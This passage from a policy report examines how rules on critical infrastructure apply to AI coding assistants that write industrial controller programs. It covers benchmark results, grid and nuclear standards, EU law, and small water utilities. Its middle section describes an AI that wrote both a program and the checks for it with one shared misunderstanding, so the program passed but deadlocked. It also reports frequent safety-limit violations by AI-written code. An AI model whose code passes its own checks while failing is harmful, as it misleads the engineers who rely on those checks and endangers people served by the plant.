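Much of this equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors, run a program and set outputs in a repeating cycle called a scan. Engineers often write the program in a language called Structured Text. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) lists AI assistants that Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R have built into their programming software. It also reports results for Spec2Control, a system from the equipment maker ABB that turns plain-English descriptions into control diagrams. By its developers' own measurements, Spec2Control made 98.6% of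 the connections correctly across 65 test cases and cut engineering effort by 94% to 96%.

Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built an AI assistant for a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it into the controller. The engineer has to trigger each step that affects the machine. The list of signals and labels wasn't enough for the model to write suitable code, so the researchers also had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran.

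In their example, the engineer loaded the program as soon as it compiled. That is harmless with metal discs but would be a poor habit at a waterworks, because compiling shows little about how a program will behave. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 controller tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of attempts compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly.

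Chen and colleagues then tested how many of 157 faulty programs less frequent checks would miss. Checking every fifth scan missed 34, and checking only the last scan missed 98. Many of the errors were brief and had corrected themselves by the end. An engineer who loads a new program and checks whether the tank ends up at the right level is doing something close to the last-scan check.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected AI-written programs to simulated machinery, so each command changed the machine and its sensors fed back into the program. In hard tasks, independent jobs had to share equipment. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which wrote each program in one attempt without tools. A safety violation is a breach of a stated limit, such as a forbidden movement, and can occur even when the program completes its task.

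| Task | Result | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving devices | Completed the task | 73% | 76% | 16% |
| Moving devices | Violated a safety limit | 2% | 7% | 65% |
| Handling workpieces | Completed the task | 98% | 93% | 28% |
| Handling workpieces | Violated a safety limit | 0% | 2% | 32% |

Stronger models have appeared since, and an agent that could test its own program might do better. But Kim and colleagues also tried four published methods that add checking and repair to GPT-5.5, and none consistently beat a single attempt.

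One of those methods produced a clear example of a common-cause error. The AI wrote both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver and the formal properties used to check it. Both required the receiver to confirm that it held the piece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper had let go. The program passed its checks but waited forever for the confirmation. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests in a separate session before it wrote any code, and used the tests to choose among five candidate programs. Together with compiler repairs, this raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%, but they warn that the code and the tests can still contain the same misunderstanding.

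Neither study tested human engineers on the same tasks, so neither shows that AI is worse than people. Both show that a plant needs to test how a program behaves before it goes live. Usually no law requires an outsider to check that the plant has done this.

### Grid security standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards, the CIP standards, for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States. Regional bodies audit the utilities and are the closest equivalent in ordinary infrastructure to aviation's inspectors. The standards already sort systems into tiers by how much their loss would affect the grid.

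The clause that comes closest to covering coding tools is in CIP-010, the standard on managing changes. Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations*, an article for the Texas regional body, explains that utilities must verify the source and integrity of software before installing it. Her list covers operating systems, firmware, commercial and open-source software, and security patches, but not software that a utility writes for itself. The clause is meant to stop attackers from slipping malicious code into updates. By checking a supplier's digital signature, a utility can confirm that a file came from the supplier, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it.

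The check applies only ["when methods are available to do so"](#), according to Inside Privacy's *FERC approves new cybersecurity standards for supply chain risk management*, so it may not cover old equipment whose maker never signed its software. FERC also noted in its 2025 proposal on a related standard that most grid systems count as "low impact" and face fewer requirements. Most local distribution networks fall outside the CIP standards.

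NERC is revising these standards, but the changes would not apply to coding assistants. The planned supply-chain standard would cover more equipment and make utilities reassess their suppliers more often, according to *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* by Fortress Information Security, which sells such assessments. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a separate idea, a parallel "100-series" of standards better suited to cloud and third-party services. That series might be the natural place to cover coding assistants, since most run on their vendors' servers, but NERC is only exploring it so far.

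Building on the existing change rules would be simpler. Utilities with medium- or high-impact systems already have to authorise and document changes to their standard configuration, including custom software. NERC could require a provenance record in that documentation, and its auditors would know where to find it.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the exception in infrastructure because a regulator reviews a reactor's safety software before the plant relies on it. Its rules on software tools resemble aviation's. Under IEEE 7-4.3.2, an engineering standard that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts with some reservations, developers either validate a tool or use it in a way that lets later verification catch its errors. An AI coding assistant would fit under the second option, though how well the checks work is an open question here, as it is elsewhere.

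The nuclear regulators' work on AI adds little for developers who want to use an AI assistant. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on AI systems in nuclear applications. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper covers managing AI based on the consequences of its failure and how autonomously it acts, which is broadly a tiered approach. But CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

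### IEC 62443 and the 2025 guidance

IEC 62443 is the main family of international security standards for operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical plant. One part, 62443-4-1, covers how suppliers develop their products. It requires secure coding rules, code reviews and testers who are independent of the developers, so it sets more requirements for how software is made than the grid standards do. These requirements apply equally to AI-written code, but the standard has no counterpart to DO-330. Its security levels are based on the capability of the attackers a system should withstand, not on how many people a failure could kill. A chlorine controller that nobody can reach from outside might need only modest protection against attackers, even though its failure could harm a town. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

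The most relevant official guidance on AI is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), published by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It is voluntary and concerns AI that works inside the plant. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

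CISA and its partners come close to addressing coding assistants in two passages of their guidance. They expect that equipment makers will sell devices with AI that can engineer and modify control functions. Where AI actively updates control logic, they want safety limits and points at which a person can intervene. An agent with Kersting and Benndorf's fourth level of access could make such updates if the engineer's confirmation were removed. The guidance does not cover an assistant that drafts code on a laptop for an engineer to load, although the resulting program could be identical.

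### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. It leaves out certified aviation products, medical devices and cars, which are regulated separately, so it applies mainly where the older safety rules are weakest. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties, including secure design and technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027.

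Manufacturers must also keep an inventory of the components in their software. In the blog post *SBOMs Under Pressure*, Trent (2026) explains how these inventories miss AI-written code. An assistant may reproduce a vulnerable function from an old library in slightly different words, and a manufacturer who searches its inventory for that library will find nothing. The Act doesn't require anyone to record which parts of a product an AI wrote.

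The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could accommodate a record of AI use fairly easily, because the technical documentation has to describe how the manufacturer designed and developed the product. The European Commission could issue guidance asking manufacturers to list AI tools there. But authorities normally see this file only on request, and for most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. Routers and network switches face a stricter procedure. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have put industrial controllers in a stricter class too, but the final law doesn't.

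### Why the EU AI Act doesn't reach the coding tool

The EU's AI Act lists critical infrastructure among its high-risk uses, but the category covers only AI that serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which include an AI that senses water pressure and one that adjusts traffic lights, are all systems that operate within the infrastructure. An AI that helped write the program for an ordinary pressure controller isn't a component of the waterworks, so the category doesn't cover it.

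The Act's other route to high-risk status, for AI in regulated products such as machinery, leads to the same result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind courts even when final, but a contrary reading would be hard to reconcile with the Act's definition.

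Even for AI that runs in the infrastructure, the category is narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, notes that it applies only if a government has designated the operator as a "critical entity", so the same system at an undesignated waterworks would not be covered. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the new timetable, set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. Systems already in use by December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

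American states have also begun to legislate, with a similar focus on AI in operation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system wholly or partly controls. It does not address the use of an AI assistant to write a controller's program before the plant starts operating.

### Product law, licences or contracts

None of these provisions currently covers the coding tool, but regulators could extend several of them. The table compares the three main ways to apply a tiered rule like the one illustrated earlier.

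| Route | Who must comply | Who would check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act | The company that sells the controller or software | Market authorities, mostly after the sale | Programs that a plant's own engineers write; equipment already installed |
| The operator's licence or binding security standards | The utility | Its existing regulator or auditor | Small and unlicensed operators; code that a supplier won't show |
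| Procurement contracts | The supplier, towards one customer | The customer | Buyers with little bargaining power; old contracts; in-house code |

Under product law, a small waterworks benefits without doing anything, because the supplier has done the work before the sale. But a tiered rule depends on how much harm a failure could do, and the seller of a general-purpose controller doesn't know that, since the same controller may dose chlorine or open a car-park barrier. Product law therefore suits the software inside the controller better than the program that engineers later load into it, where Kim and colleagues found the dangerous mistakes.

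The operator knows what each controller does, so the tiers themselves fit better in the operator's licence, which can also cover changes made years after installation. For large power companies in North America, this would add to existing audits. A utility still couldn't report which parts of a supplier's firmware an AI wrote unless the supplier told it, so the utility would have to require that information in its contracts.

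Contracts are the quickest way to impose such rules because they need no new law. CISA and its partners already urge operators to demand component inventories and details of AI features from suppliers, and McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities can pass the AI Act's high-risk duties on to suppliers through procurement documents. A national grid company could insist on provenance records now, but a town that buys one controller every 15 years would have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

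A workable scheme would probably have the operator assign the tier, legally require the manufacturer to supply the records, and use the contract to cover anything specific to one plant.

### Small utilities and old equipment

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people. A rule requiring a second person to check code would do little at a plant with one technician, and there may be no colleague to notice if that technician quietly uses a chatbot. Such plants often hire an outside firm, called a systems integrator, to write their controller programs. Treating the integrator as the manufacturer would let regulators reach many small plants through far fewer companies, and an integrator can more easily afford a second engineer or a simulated plant for testing.

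Inspection is the harder part, as the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2023. State inspectors already visit water systems every few years to look at wells, tanks and treatment. That March, the agency told states to examine the security of operational technology during those visits. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and water industry associations joined them. A court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. Checking whether an AI wrote a pump program, and who reviewed it, would add to the same inspectors' work. A regulator could reasonably start by requiring records and inspecting only after an incident.

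Controllers often stay in service for 20 years or more, and the program in the plant may no longer match the archived copy. Applying the rules to every existing program would be impractical, so the tiers would have to apply when somebody changes one. That would create an incentive to leave faulty programs alone. The harm would be greatest with code whose programmers retired long ago, where AI might help most by explaining it. Regulators would reduce this harm by letting AI read and document old programs without restriction and applying the requirements only to code that goes into the controller.

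### Delay against haste

The attacks of autumn 2026 raise the question of whether infrastructure operators have time for extra checks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted hacks since September. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026) reported the FBI's warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. If attackers move faster, a utility that waits for a second engineer to check an AI-written repair stays exposed for longer.

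Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent check takes ten days and lowers the chance that the repair causes a dangerous malfunction from 3% to 1%. Suppose also that an attack and a bad repair would do equal harm.

| Situation | Chance of an attack per day | Risk from waiting ten days | Risk the check removes | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise in attacks | 0.1% | about 1% | 2% | Wait for the check |
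| Attacks triple | 0.3% | about 3% | 2% | Install at once |
| Attacks triple, but the utility blocks remote access | 0.03% | about 0.3% | 2% | Wait for the check |

A rise in attacks can therefore justify haste, but only if the utility has no other way to protect itself while it waits, and it usually has one. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. When attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the device was reachable from the internet and still had its default password. Fixing this took no new code, so a tiered rule would not have delayed it.

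The grid standards already leave time for a ten-day check. For their more important systems, utilities have 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or adopt a plan to reduce the risk in the meantime. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw and nobody can block it by other means, a tiered rule should let the utility install the repair first, keep the old program ready to restore, and have a different engineer check the change within days.
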